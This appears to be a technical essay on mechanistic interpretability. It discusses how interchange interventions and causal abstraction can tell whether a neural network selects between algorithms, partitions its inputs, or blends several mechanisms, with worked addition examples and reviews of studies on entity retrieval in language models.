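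A network always outputs something, so the researcher must decide in advance what counts as failure. If the null activations work like the number zero, the output will be 9. This case would resemble Minka and Winn's use of zero as the default value when a gate is off. But activations near zero don't necessarily represent the number zero, and the network might instead behave as if Y + Z had some typical value.

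Breakdown alone is weak evidence, since almost any damage to a network can spoil its answers. The early-selection model makes two more specific predictions. First, all null values should have the same effect. If the researcher takes $P_{YZ}$ from (4, 2, 8) in one run and from (3, 9, 5) in another, the output for the base (9, 1, 1) should be the same both times. With late selection, it would be 19 in the first run and 23 in the second. Second, a null $P_{YZ}$ should cause damage only when the output depends on that variable, so a base with S = 1 should be unaffected.

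When S is swapped also matters. On (9, 1, 1), early selection leaves $P_{XY}$ null. If the researcher swaps in S = 1 before the branches run, branch 1 computes 9 + 1 = 10 and the model returns 10 + 1 = 11, the correct total. If the swap comes after the branches have run, $P_{XY}$ is still null and the model cannot compute the total. This later swap is a joint intervention on the high-level model that takes S from the source and holds both partial sums at their values on the base.

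With late selection, both partial sums are present, so the total stays at 11 no matter when the swap occurs. A researcher could therefore repeat the swap of S at successive layers of a network. Swaps that leave the answer correct in earlier layers but make it wrong in later ones would support early selection. Swaps that leave it correct in every layer would be consistent with either late selection or an inert alignment.

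### Is a switch a cause?

If S never changes the answer, it is unclear whether S causes the answer. *Causation and the Price of Transitivity* (Hall, 2000) discusses the same problem in philosophy, using the example of an engineer who flips a switch as a train approaches. The train takes the right-hand track instead of the left-hand one, but the tracks meet again further on, so it reaches its destination either way. In a gated model, S corresponds to the position of the switch, the branches to the tracks, and the answer to the train's arrival.

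Sartorio (2005), in *Causes As Difference-Makers*, argues that the flip did not cause the arrival. McHugh, in *Unraveling Sartorio's Difference-Making Principle*, reconstructs her argument as starting from the constraint that if an event caused an outcome, its absence would not have caused the same outcome. Flipping the switch and leaving it alone each determine the train's route and do nothing more to bring about the arrival. So if one caused the arrival, the other would have caused it too, which the constraint forbids. The same argument applies to (4, 2, 8), where S = 1 and S = 2 both lead to 14.

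The constraint is weaker than requiring the outcome to change when the cause is absent. In an example of what philosophers call preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so the outcome doesn't depend on her throw. But her failure to throw would not have caused the bottle to break, so under the constraint her throw can still count as the cause.

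The argument that the flip is a cause relies on transitivity, the principle that a cause of a cause of an outcome is also a cause of that outcome. The flip caused the train to be on the right-hand track, and being on that track caused it to arrive. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, distinguishes production from dependence, in which the outcome would have been different without the cause, and holds that only production is transitive. Yablo (2004), in *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation*, argues that transitivity does not always hold. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* treats the judgment that a switch is not a cause as widely shared and as one a good theory should match.

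Formal definitions of causation divide on the question too. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, compare several of them on a switch that controls two circuits. One circuit is on when the switch is up and the other when it is down, and a light is on if either circuit is:

$$C_1 = S, \qquad C_2 = \neg S, \qquad Y = C_1 \lor C_2$$

The light is on whether the switch is up or down. But under a definition that Halpern published in 2015, based on his earlier work with Pearl, the switch is a cause. The test is whether changing the switch could change the outcome while some other variables stay at their actual values. When the switch is up, $C_2$ is off. If we keep $C_2$ off and move the switch down, the light goes out.

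The unused circuit is off, just as the unused branch is null under early selection. The same test on (4, 2, 8) holds $P_{YZ}$ at ∅ and changes S to 2. The model then fails instead of returning 14, so S is a cause of the answer. With late selection, the actual value of $P_{YZ}$ is 10. Holding it there and changing S to 2 still gives 14, and no other choice of variables to hold fixed changes that result. Under Halpern's definition, then, S causes the answer only if the unused branch hasn't run.

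Lee and Bareinboim propose a definition under which a switch is not a cause. A researcher may hold a variable fixed, at any value, only if changing the supposed cause would not affect that variable. With early selection, S affects both partial sums, so neither can be held fixed. With late selection, the researcher could set $P_{YZ}$ to 14, so that changing S from 1 to 2 changes the output from 14 to 18. But S = 2 would pass the same test with $P_{XY}$, and the definition excludes any cause whose alternative does equally well, so S does not count as a cause here either.

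If a switch is not a cause, an explanation of why the network answered 14 doesn't need to mention S. The perfect score for an inert alignment is then to be expected, because the answer doesn't depend on S. S determines which branch the output uses, so a test of S needs an outcome that reveals the branch. The joint interventions provide one, because the output's response to a swapped partial sum shows which branch it used.

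If a switch counts as a cause, then S is a cause of every answer, even though swapping S alone may never change one. S being a cause is therefore no reason to trust a high IIA for S. Under Halpern's definition, the evidence would have to come from a joint intervention that holds the unused branch at its null value.

A variable can also help explain a network without causing its output. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, a causal explanation lets us work out what would happen if things were different. Suppose the network's stored value for Y + Z were changed to 14 on the input (4, 2, 8). The network would output 14 if S = 1 and 18 if S = 2, so we can't predict its output from an account that leaves out S.

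Whether something is a switch can depend on how much detail the model includes, as Lee and Bareinboim show with preemption. In a model with only the two throws and the bottle, the bottle breaks if Suzy throws, or if Billy throws and Suzy doesn't. Given that Billy throws, the bottle breaks whether or not Suzy does, and the equation has the same form as the one for the light. The two cases differ only when the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle.

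A network could use branch 2 as a backup that takes over when branch 1 produces nothing. On ordinary inputs, this might look the same as early selection by S. To distinguish the two, a researcher could remove $P_{XY}$ while the network processes (4, 2, 8). In the gated model, S stays at 1 and the output still depends on $P_{XY}$, so the network no longer outputs 14. If branch 2 is a backup, it computes 2 + 8 = 10 and the network still outputs 14.

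## Listing or partitioning algorithms without a selection variable

A gated model is a strong hypothesis because it contains both a rule for choosing between algorithms and a variable that represents the choice. Flat disjunctive models and partitioned models are weaker hypotheses. A flat disjunctive model lists several algorithms without specifying which one the network uses on each input. A partitioned model assigns each input to one algorithm but has no variable for the assignment.

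### A list of algorithms

Suppose a researcher thinks that a network adds some pair of its three numbers first, but doesn't know which pair. The researcher picks a part of the network that seems to hold the partial sum and swaps its activations from the source (3, 9, 5) into a run on the base (4, 2, 8). The output depends on what that part carries:

| Content of the swapped part | Output |
|---|---|
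| X + Y | 12 + 8 = 20 |
| Y + Z | 4 + 14 = 18 |
| X + Z | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| X | 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 |
| Y | 4 + 9 + 8 = 21 |
| Z | 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 |
| X + Y + Z | 17 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 14 |

Under the flat disjunctive model, 20, 18 and 10 all count as successes. There are 28 possible sums, so a uniform guess succeeds 3 times in 28, or about 11% of the time. With only one of the three models, a uniform guess would succeed once in 28.

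The list still rules out the other 25 outputs, including the remaining five in the table.

But wrong hypotheses pass more often than a uniform guess does. If the swapped part has no effect, the output matches at least one of the three predictions for about 19% of random pairs, compared with 7% for the XY-first model alone. If the part carries the finished total, the rates rise to 27% and 10%. Each algorithm added to the list makes the test easier to pass. If the list included the first seven rows of the table, a quarter of all possible outputs would pass, including the output produced when the part carries the finished total.

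The flat disjunctive model also allows the network to be inconsistent. Suppose the same swap with a different source, (1, 10, 2), gives 16. The YZ-first model predicts this, since 4 + 12 = 16, while the XY-first model predicts 19. If the network gave 20 with the earlier source, it would seem to add X and Y first in one run and Y and Z first in the other, on the same base. Both outputs are on the list, so both count as successes. A model that assigned (4, 2, 8) to one algorithm would fail on at least one output.

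### Combining models by partitioning the inputs

Pîslar and colleagues make such assignments with an operation they call "combine". It starts from several causal models that have the same input and output variables but separate intermediate variables. The researcher divides the inputs into cells $\Delta_1, \Delta_2$ and so on, one for each model. In the notation for branches, the combined model is

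$$V_j = \begin{cases} f_j(x) & \text{if } x \in \Delta_j \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad O = h_j(V_j, x) \quad \text{if } x \in \Delta_j$$

In the example, the cells depend on X. The XY-first model applies when X is at most 3, the YZ-first model when X is 4, 5 or 6, and a third model when X is above 6. The YZ-first model therefore applies to the input (4, 2, 8), so $P_{YZ}$ is 10, the intermediate variables of the other two models are null, and the output is 4 + 10 = 14.

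The third model, which Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model, has only one intermediate variable, the total, and copies it to the output. It fits any network that adds correctly, as long as the aligned part is large enough to carry the whole effect of the input on the answer. A researcher who assigned every input to this model would get a perfect score but learn nothing about how the network adds. Assigning every input to the XY-first model would be much more informative but might be wrong.

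To describe this trade-off, Pîslar and colleagues measure a combined model's faithfulness by its IIA and define its strength as the share of inputs outside the trivial model's cell:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{trivial}}|}{\text{number of inputs}}$$

In the example, 400 of the 1,000 inputs have X above 6, so the strength is 60%.

Strength measures how many inputs a model covers, not how much it explains about them. For instance, a model whose only intermediate variable is X aligns well with the early layers of the fine-tuned GPT-2. It could have high strength there, even though it implies only that the network still stores X separately.

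To find the cells, Pîslar and colleagues build an evaluation graph for each non-trivial model. Each input is a node. For each pair of inputs they run two swaps, with each input serving once as the base and once as the source. The edge between the inputs has a weight of 1 if both swaps match the model's prediction, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does. The IIA for a set of n inputs is the average weight of the edges between them:

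$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} w(i,j)$$

For the addition task, each graph has 1,000 nodes and 499,500 possible edges. If a model is perfectly faithful on all inputs, every edge in its graph has a weight of 1.

The researcher sets a faithfulness threshold λ, and a greedy algorithm then partitions the inputs. For each model, the algorithm sorts the unassigned inputs by how well connected they are and adds them to a set as long as the set's IIA stays at or above λ. It assigns the largest set to the corresponding model as its cell, then repeats the process with the remaining inputs until it can't assign any more to these models. It assigns the rest to the trivial model.

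Pîslar and colleagues illustrate this with eight inputs, two models and a threshold of 40%. One model has an IIA of 29% over all eight inputs but 45% over a set of five. Those five become its cell. The other model has no edges among the remaining three inputs, so those inputs go to the trivial model. The combined model has a strength of 5/8, or 62%.

The greedy algorithm may miss larger cells. Li and colleagues note that finding the largest set in which every swap works is NP-hard in general, so they use a greedy search too. The combined model also reuses the alignments that DAS learned for each model separately, on pairs from the whole task. An alignment trained only on a model's own cell might fit that cell better.

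At thresholds below 100%, a cell can contain inputs that don't belong there. Suppose a model is right for most inputs in a cell, but every swap involving one of the other inputs fails. Those other inputs can make up about 11% of the cell at a threshold of 80%, and 2.5% at a threshold of 95%.

### What the combinations cover

Pîslar and colleagues applied the method to layer 7 of their fine-tuned addition model, one of the middle layers with intermediate scores. They used thresholds of 100%, 95%, 90% and 80%.

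At high thresholds, combining the XY-first model with a model for a single number, X or Y, covered more inputs than any of those models alone. The same was true of combining the model for Z with the YZ-first or XZ-first model. Combining all the models worked best. These differences disappeared at a threshold of 80%.

In each of these pairs, one model has an unprocessed number as its variable and the other has a partial sum. A network that uses a single algorithm could produce this pattern if it finished its first addition by layer 7 on some inputs but not on others. Pîslar and colleagues describe the cells as different points in a computation. So a good fit for such a pair is not yet evidence that the network chooses between two orders of addition.

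Their other task is Boolean logic. Each input is an expression of the form

$$OP_1\big(OP_2(X)\; B\; OP_3(Y)\big)$$

where X and Y are True or False, B is "and" or "or", and each OP either negates what follows or leaves it unchanged. This gives 64 possible inputs. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate all of them correctly.

They considered two algorithms. One evaluates the expression inside the brackets and then applies the outer operator. The other uses De Morgan's laws to move the outer operator inside first, so that ¬(¬X ∧ Y) becomes X ∨ ¬Y. They derived models from these algorithms with one intermediate variable each, such as X, $OP_2$, $OP_2(X)$, or $V = OP_1(OP_2(X))$, which only the De Morgan algorithm computes.

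At layer 10 and 100% faithfulness, each model alone covered at most about half of the inputs. Combining the model for $OP_2(X)$ with the model for either X or $OP_2$ raised coverage to 75%, and combining the models for $OP_2$ and V raised it to 88%. At a faithfulness threshold of 80%, each model alone covered all 64 inputs.

These combinations don't directly compare the two algorithms either, since both start from X and $OP_2$. A direct comparison would combine V with a variable that only the first algorithm computes, such as the value of the whole expression inside the brackets.

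### How much coverage comes for free

The greedy algorithm assigns the best model in a combination its cell first, and each further model can only add to the coverage. A combination therefore always covers at least as many inputs as its best model does alone. The result depends on how much the coverage grows, and some growth can occur even if the alignments have no effect.

Suppose the part of the network aligned with $OP_2(X)$ in the Boolean task has no effect on the output. On 32 inputs, half of the total, the other operand alone determines the value of the bracketed expression, because it is False in an "and" or True in an "or". The high-level model therefore correctly predicts that swapping $OP_2(X)$ between these inputs won't change the output, so this alignment covers 50% of the inputs at 100% faithfulness.

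X is True in 16 of the remaining 32 inputs. Swapping X between any two of these 16 should also change nothing, because X has the same value in both. An inert alignment for X can therefore cover these 16, which brings the combination to 48 of 64 inputs, or 75%.

Pîslar and colleagues report exactly this coverage for the combination of X and $OP_2(X)$. Their alignments are probably not inert, because each single model had an IIA of at least 80% over all 64 inputs, and inert alignments for these variables would score about 75%. But two inert alignments would also raise coverage from 50% to 75%, so that increase is not evidence for two computational states. For $OP_2$ and V, inert alignments also reach at most 75%, so they cannot explain the 88%.

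The problem is smaller for addition, where changing a partial sum nearly always changes the answer. An inert alignment for $P_{XY}$ passes every swap between inputs with the same X + Y. The largest such group, with X + Y = 11, contains 100 inputs. Three inert alignments, one for each order of addition, could together cover 27% of the inputs at 100% faithfulness.

In the earlier paper *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues tested a BERT language model that they had fine-tuned to judge how two sentences are logically related. For each of several high-level models, they looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap worked in both directions. They accepted a set only if it contained at least one informative pair, which ruled out inert alignments.

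The best high-level model had a variable for the relation between the two sentences' object phrases with their quantifiers removed, so "no bread" and "some bread" would both become "bread". It held on 383 of 1,000 sampled examples. The same model held on only 7 in an LSTM, an older type of network that did much worse on the task.

One informative pair rules out an inert alignment, but not an alignment with a part of the network that carries the wrong quantity. Suppose the part aligned with $P_{XY}$ carries the full sum X + Y + Z. Copying its value from a run on (3, 9, 8) into a run on (4, 2, 8) gives 20, which is also what the XY-first model predicts (12 + 8). The two hypotheses agree whenever the base and source have the same Z, so all 100 inputs with Z = 8 could form a perfectly faithful cell for the XY-first model, and most of the pairs in it would be informative. A researcher should check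 what the inputs in a cell have in common and whether a different hypothesis would also fit them.

Li and colleagues found a case where the shared property was easy to see. They searched the language model Llama-3.1-8B for a subspace that represents the language spoken in a city. The IIA on held-out prompts was only 14.3%. They then grouped the cities into "buckets", their name for cells, and found buckets with an IIA of about 98% that corresponded almost exactly to English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so an inert alignment would also succeed within each language and fail between languages. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general.

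### The partition takes the place of S

Replacing S throughout the early-selection model with g(x), the number of the cell that contains x, gives the combined model. The condition S = j becomes g(x) = j, which is the same as $x \in \Delta_j$. The combined model has no selection variable because the equations for the intermediate variables and the output all test the input directly.

The two models give the same output on every input. They also agree under every intervention that leaves S alone, including interventions on partial sums, because S then always equals g(x). The only difference is that the early-selection model also predicts what happens when a researcher sets S to a value that conflicts with the input. The partitioned model has no variable to set for this experiment.

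A partitioned model doesn't need null values. In a version that corresponds to late selection, every branch runs on every input, and only the equation for the output tests which cell the input is in. Swaps between inputs in different cells can distinguish this version from the one with null values, but Pîslar and colleagues leave these swaps out of their score, which averages edges within each cell. In their three-way example, with cells of 300, 300 and 400 inputs, about 66% of all pairs contain inputs from different cells.

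The evaluation graphs do include these pairs. Suppose a network follows the late-selection model, with S = 1 if X is at most 5 and S = 2 otherwise. Consider the XY-first model's edge between (4, 2, 8) and (9, 1, 6). With (4, 2, 8) as the base, swapping in $P_{XY} = 10$ gives 18, as the XY-first model predicts. With (9, 1, 6) as the base, the network does not use $P_{XY}$ and returns 16, whereas the XY-first model predicts 6 + 6 = 12. Only one of the two swaps succeeds, so the edge has a weight of 0.5.

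With early selection, $P_{XY}$ is null on (9, 1, 6), so the swap into (4, 2, 8) also fails and the edge weight is 0. A researcher could therefore look at the edges between the XY-first and YZ-first cells. Many edges of weight 0.5, all failing in the same direction, would support late selection.

Li and colleagues examined swaps within and between two buckets in their "(A and B) or C" experiment. "A and B" was always false in one bucket and always true in the other. The location aligned with the final answer actually carried C, and swaps there worked well within each bucket but poorly between them.

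When "A and B" is true, the answer is always True, so a swap between two such inputs should not change the output. But suppose "A and B" is true in the base and all three conditions are false in the source. Swapping the answer should then give False, but the network still outputs True because only C has changed.

Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the high-level model as a variable. DAS aligned it almost perfectly with a different token position in the same layer. This located the boundary between the buckets in the network, but "A and B" is not a selection variable, because a single algorithm that computes "A and B" and then combines it with C accounts for both buckets. A good partition may therefore mean that the high-level model lacks an ordinary intermediate variable, not that the network has several algorithms.

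### From a list of inputs to a rule

The threshold on X in the example from Pîslar and colleagues is only an illustration. Their greedy algorithm finds cells that are lists of inputs, with no rule for what the inputs in a cell have in common, so the lists can't be used to assign an unlisted input to a cell.

Pîslar and colleagues also do not report a test on held-out inputs. They choose and score the cells on the same evaluation graphs, which contain all 1,000 sums and all 64 Boolean expressions. They trained the alignments on 256,000 pairs from the addition task and 4,096 from the Boolean task, which is the number of ordered pairs that 64 inputs can form.

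Some of the coverage may come from chance. If a few inputs happen to have successful swaps with each other, the algorithm can put them in the same cell even if the network processes them differently. A stricter test would use 800 of the sums to find the cells, look for a rule that describes those cells, and use the rule to predict which cell each of the other 200 sums belongs to. The researcher could then run swaps on those 200 and compare the IIA with the score for a random assignment to cells of the same sizes.

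Li and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which bucket an unseen input belongs to. In one experiment, they gave the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?". The high-level model had one variable, the position of the relevant statement in the list. Swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of prompt pairs.

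The prompts on which this model worked were mostly about statements near the beginning or end of the list. A classifier that used only the position learned to put prompts about the first three statements and the last one in the faithful bucket. On the prompts in that bucket, the IIA was 90%, and 81% of the pairs worked in both directions.

Another classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. This classifier raised the two figures to 98% and 97%. The network's activations therefore contain information about where the positional model works, beyond the position itself. But like a probe, the classifier doesn't show that the network uses this information to choose a mechanism. To test whether the features act as a selection variable, a researcher would have to change them and check whether the network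 switches mechanisms.

### What separates the three kinds of model

Of the three models, the gated model is the strongest hypothesis and the flat disjunctive model is the weakest. If a gated model is correct, the partitioned model with the same rule g is also correct. If a partitioned model is correct, the network uses one of the listed algorithms on each input, so the flat disjunctive model is also correct. Neither implication holds in reverse.

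To distinguish a partitioned model from a flat disjunctive one, a researcher must determine which partial sum the network uses on an input not used to find the rule. Suppose the proposed rule is again that the network adds X and Y first when X is at most 5, and the researcher tests it on (2, 3, 7), which sums to 12. The source input is (3, 9, 5), where both partial sums are available.

According to the partitioned model, swapping $P_{XY}$ gives 12 + 7 = 19 and swapping $P_{YZ}$ leaves the answer at 12. The flat disjunctive model also allows the opposite result, in which swapping $P_{XY}$ has no effect and swapping $P_{YZ}$ gives 2 + 14 = 16. If this result appeared on many new inputs with X at most 5, the rule would be wrong, but the list of algorithms could still be right. If both swaps changed the answer on the same input, neither model would fit, because the network would be using both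 partial sums.

To distinguish a gated model from a partitioned one, a researcher has to change the choice of algorithm while keeping the input fixed, using joint interchange interventions on the selection variable S and the partial sums. If swapping no part of the network changes that choice, the partitioned model may still be correct.

### When a partition is enough

A researcher who has only swapped partial sums has no reason to prefer a gated model to the partitioned model with the same rule, since both models make the same predictions for all of those experiments. The partitioned model is a weaker claim, and it doesn't require the researcher to align S with the part of the network that represents the choice. The search for that alignment can give a high score to an inert subspace.

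The network may have no place that encodes S. If it tests the size of X separately in each branch, the partitioned model describes it correctly and the gated model doesn't. A failed search for S can't establish that S is absent, because DAS may have been run on the wrong layer or with the wrong number of dimensions. But the partitioned model doesn't depend on the result of the search.

For many purposes, a researcher needs only the rule g. It indicates which inputs the XY-first model can be trusted on, and which inputs the network would handle worse if $P_{YZ}$ were removed. A partition that assigns many inputs to the trivial model is also useful, because it shows where the known algorithms don't explain the network.

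A researcher who wants to control which branch the network uses needs more than a partition. Suppose the YZ-first branch makes mistakes and the XY-first branch doesn't. The partitioned model shows which inputs are at risk, but the researcher can't use it to make the network process them with the XY-first branch. A gated model with a tested alignment makes this possible, because the researcher can set S to 1 on those inputs.

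## Models in which several mechanisms act at once

Gated and partitioned models give each input to a single branch. In a graded mixture, several mechanisms contribute to the output on the same input. This can easily happen in a language model, which gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Different parts of the network can add to the same score. If $u_j(a, x)$ is the support that mechanism j gives to answer a on input x, the total score of a is

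$$Y_a(x) = \sum_j w_j(x)\, u_j(a, x)$$

The weights $w_j(x)$ may depend on the input. Late selection is the limiting case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so only the selected branch affects the scores.

Suppose the XY-first and YZ-first mechanisms have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and each gives 10 points to the total it computes and none to the others. For the input (4, 2, 8), both mechanisms compute 14, which scores 10 for any weights that sum to 1. If a researcher fixes $P_{XY}$ at 12, the XY-first mechanism computes 20 instead. The total 20 then scores 6 and 14 scores 4, which corresponds to probabilities of about 83% and 11%. If a selection variable had chosen the XY-first branch, 14 would be no more likely than any other total besides 20.

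### Telling blending from switching

Under selection, only swaps in the selected branch affect the output. In a graded mixture, swaps in either mechanism affect the scores but may leave the top answer unchanged. In the example above, fixing $P_{YZ}$ at 12 gives 16 a score of 4, while 14 still has 6, so the network still answers 14, as it would if $P_{YZ}$ had no effect. Recording only the top answer can therefore make a graded mixture look like selection.

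Averaging over inputs can make a network that uses one mechanism at a time look like one that combines them. Suppose two mechanisms support different answers, and the average probabilities of those answers are 60% and 40%. The network may divide its probability this way on every input, or it may use one mechanism alone on 60% of the inputs and the other alone on the rest. Both cases give the same averages, so the researcher has to look at the probabilities on individual inputs to distinguish them.

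### Three ways to retrieve an entity

The most detailed study of a graded mixture in language models is by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*. Their prompts list groups of entities, such as people and the foods they love, and then ask for one member of a group by naming the others. Earlier work on lists of two or three groups had found that models retrieve the answer by its group's position in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used up to 20 groups and compared three mechanisms:

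- The positional mechanism stores the position of the group in the question and retrieves the answer from that position.
- The lexical mechanism stores the entity named in the question and retrieves whatever belongs with it.
- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself and follows it back to the place where the answer appears in the list.

The reflexive mechanism solves a problem caused by word order. In "Tim loves tea", a language model processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so it can't store "tea" at the earlier word. To answer "Who loves tea?", it can copy a pointer to Tim forward to "tea" and retrieve it when the question mentions tea.

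On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of inputs for which each mechanism predicts a different answer after a swap. In one base input, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In its source input, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. The question is what Ann loves, and the answer is pie, which is in the second group.

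| Mechanism | What the source supplies | Answer on the base after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second group | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to pie | pie |
| None (the swap has no effect) | nothing | tea |

The swap replaces the network's whole activation vector at the last token of the prompt, in the last layer before the network retrieves the answer. But pie is also the source's answer, so an output of pie could mean that the swap had copied the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the source's answer to a food missing from the base, such as cod. The network did not answer cod when they swapped at the chosen layer, but it did when they swapped one layer later. So the vector at the chosen layer held a pointer whose target was missing from the base.

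The experiments tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks. They also tested two of them, gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it, on all ten tasks, which ranged from objects in boxes to musicians and their instruments. The pattern was similar across models and tasks. With 20 groups, gemma-2-2b-it followed the positional mechanism when the source's question was about the first or last group. When the question was about a middle group, that mechanism explained only about 20% of the model's answers.

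The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the other answers. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the requested entity came first in its group, the lexical mechanism dominated when it came last, and both contributed when it was in the middle. Some answers matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the group that the positional mechanism pointed to, so the network seemed to represent the position only approximately. The positional mechanism also got weaker for the middle groups as the number of groups grew, even when filler text kept the prompts equally long.

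### The fitted mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in one high-level model. They build on the combine operation of Pîslar and colleagues, but all three mechanisms contribute on every input instead of taking a cell each. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups in the base that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. In the example with Ann and Tim, these are groups 2, 1 and 3. The score of the candidate answer in group i is

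$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so the positional mechanism also gives some support to neighbouring groups. Its weight $w_{\text{pos}}$ is the same for all positions, but its width varies:

$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha \left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\, \frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

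where n is the number of groups. The second term adds support only to the answer in group $i_L$, and the third only to the answer in group $i_R$. Each has a separate weight for every position in the list.

To illustrate the equation with made-up weights, let $w_{\text{pos}}$ be 5 and the width 1. The positional term then gives 2.0 points to jam, 1.2 each to ale and pie, and 0.3 to tea. A lexical weight of 2 raises ale to 3.2, and a reflexive weight of 1 raises pie to 2.2. The probabilities are then about 58% for ale, 21% for pie, 17% for jam and 3% for tea. The top answer is the lexical one, although more than a third of its score comes from the positional term.

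To fit the weights and the width, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, and averaged the network's probabilities within each combination. They used 70% of these averages for fitting and 15% for the final test. They measured similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so identical distributions score 1 and distributions that don't overlap score 0. The table gives the results for gemma-2-2b-it on the music task by the position of the requested entity within its group.

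| High-level model | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional term only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Lexical term only | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Reflexive term only | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Positional mechanism as a single exact position | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
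| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full mixture averages 0.95. The older model, in which the network retrieves the answer from one exact position, averages 0.44. This is lower than the 0.50 for a uniform guess because the older model puts all its probability on a single answer that is often wrong. The gap between 0.95 and 0.44 overstates the importance of the other two mechanisms, since the positional term alone averages 0.76 if it can spread over neighbouring groups.

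Removing the lexical term has little effect when the requested entity comes first, and removing the reflexive term has little effect when that entity comes last. Both results agree with the swaps. These ablations remove terms from the equation rather than parts of the network, so they test which terms are necessary for the description.

The mechanisms also boosted and suppressed one another. When the lexical pointer was close to the positional one, the lexical contribution grew and the positional contribution shrank. When they were far apart, neither affected the other. The lexical contribution shrank when the lexical pointer was near the reflexive one. The equation can explain part of this, since a lexical spike gets taller when it overlaps the positional bell curve. But no weight in the equation depends on the distance between two pointers, so it can't reproduce the suppression.

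### Does the network blend on a single prompt?

A similarity of 0.95 is not enough to answer this question, because each distribution in the fit is an average over 150 swaps. If the network followed the lexical mechanism alone on half of those swaps and the positional mechanism alone on the other half, the average would still have a spike and a bell curve.

Another experiment by Gur-Arieh and colleagues is better evidence of blending. They arranged swaps in which the positional mechanism and one of the other two pointed to the same entity, and gemma-2-2b-it consistently answered with that entity. If the network switched between mechanisms, some runs would depend on position alone, and their answers would still scatter over neighbouring groups in the middle of the list. Adding the sharper signal to the vague positional one within a single run would remove this scatter.

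Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, applied the same swaps to 22 models and labelled each run with the one mechanism that predicted its answer. They describe a model as using different mechanisms on different samples, but their labels come from top answers, so a graded mixture could produce the same figures as switching. For gemma-2-2b-it, they label 26% of runs positional, 17% lexical and 24% reflexive, while 31% match neither a mechanism nor the original answer. A graded mixture with a wide bell curve would produce many unmatched answers.

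Their main finding is that the mechanisms' shares vary with positional encoding, the way a model receives information about word order. The positional mechanism had the largest share of the three in the 13 models that use rotary encoding in every layer. In the 9 models that vary the encoding between layers, the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share. In a controlled comparison of small models, confining rotary encoding to layers limited to nearby text reduced the positional share from 17.6% to 10.0%. It also reduced a probe's accuracy in reading an item's place in the list from the activations, from 95% to 83%. A weaker positional signal could explain the change in shares without any component that chooses between mechanisms.

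### Where a selection variable would fit

In these results, position dominates near the ends of the list and one of the other mechanisms dominates in the middle. The fitted equation produces this pattern without a rule g that chooses between them. The peak of a bell curve gets lower as the curve gets wider, so doubling σ halves the positional term's support for its central group. In the middle of the list, a lexical spike of unchanged height can then exceed the positional term.

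*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) offers a possible reason for the greater width. Zhou found that a question moves the network's state towards a location that represents the relevant fact's position in the sequence, and that the locations for later facts are closer together. The same amount of noise would cause more confusion between neighbouring locations there.

In the equation of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the weights are tables of numbers indexed by $i_L$ and $i_R$, and the width is a function of $i_P$. The equation has no separate variable for the weights or the width, so a researcher can't change a weight without changing a pointer. The experiments didn't separate them in the network either, because the swaps replaced the whole vector at the last token, including all three pointers and anything that might control their weights.

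At least some of the weighting must also happen after the swap. The lexical weight depends on $i_L$, which in the example is Ann's position in the base. The vector from the source can't contain this position, because Ann is in a different position in the source. The network has to find her in the base before her position there can affect the weight. A selection variable in the swapped vector therefore couldn't fully account for the weights.

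To justify a selection variable, a researcher would need to find a part of the network that controls the weights and swap it while holding the three pointers fixed. With the pointers from the example, the gated model predicts these answers:

| S taken from a prompt that uses | Answer | Answer after moving the positional pointer to group 4 |
|---|---|---|
| the positional mechanism | jam | tea |
| the lexical mechanism | ale | ale |
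| the reflexive mechanism | pie | pie |

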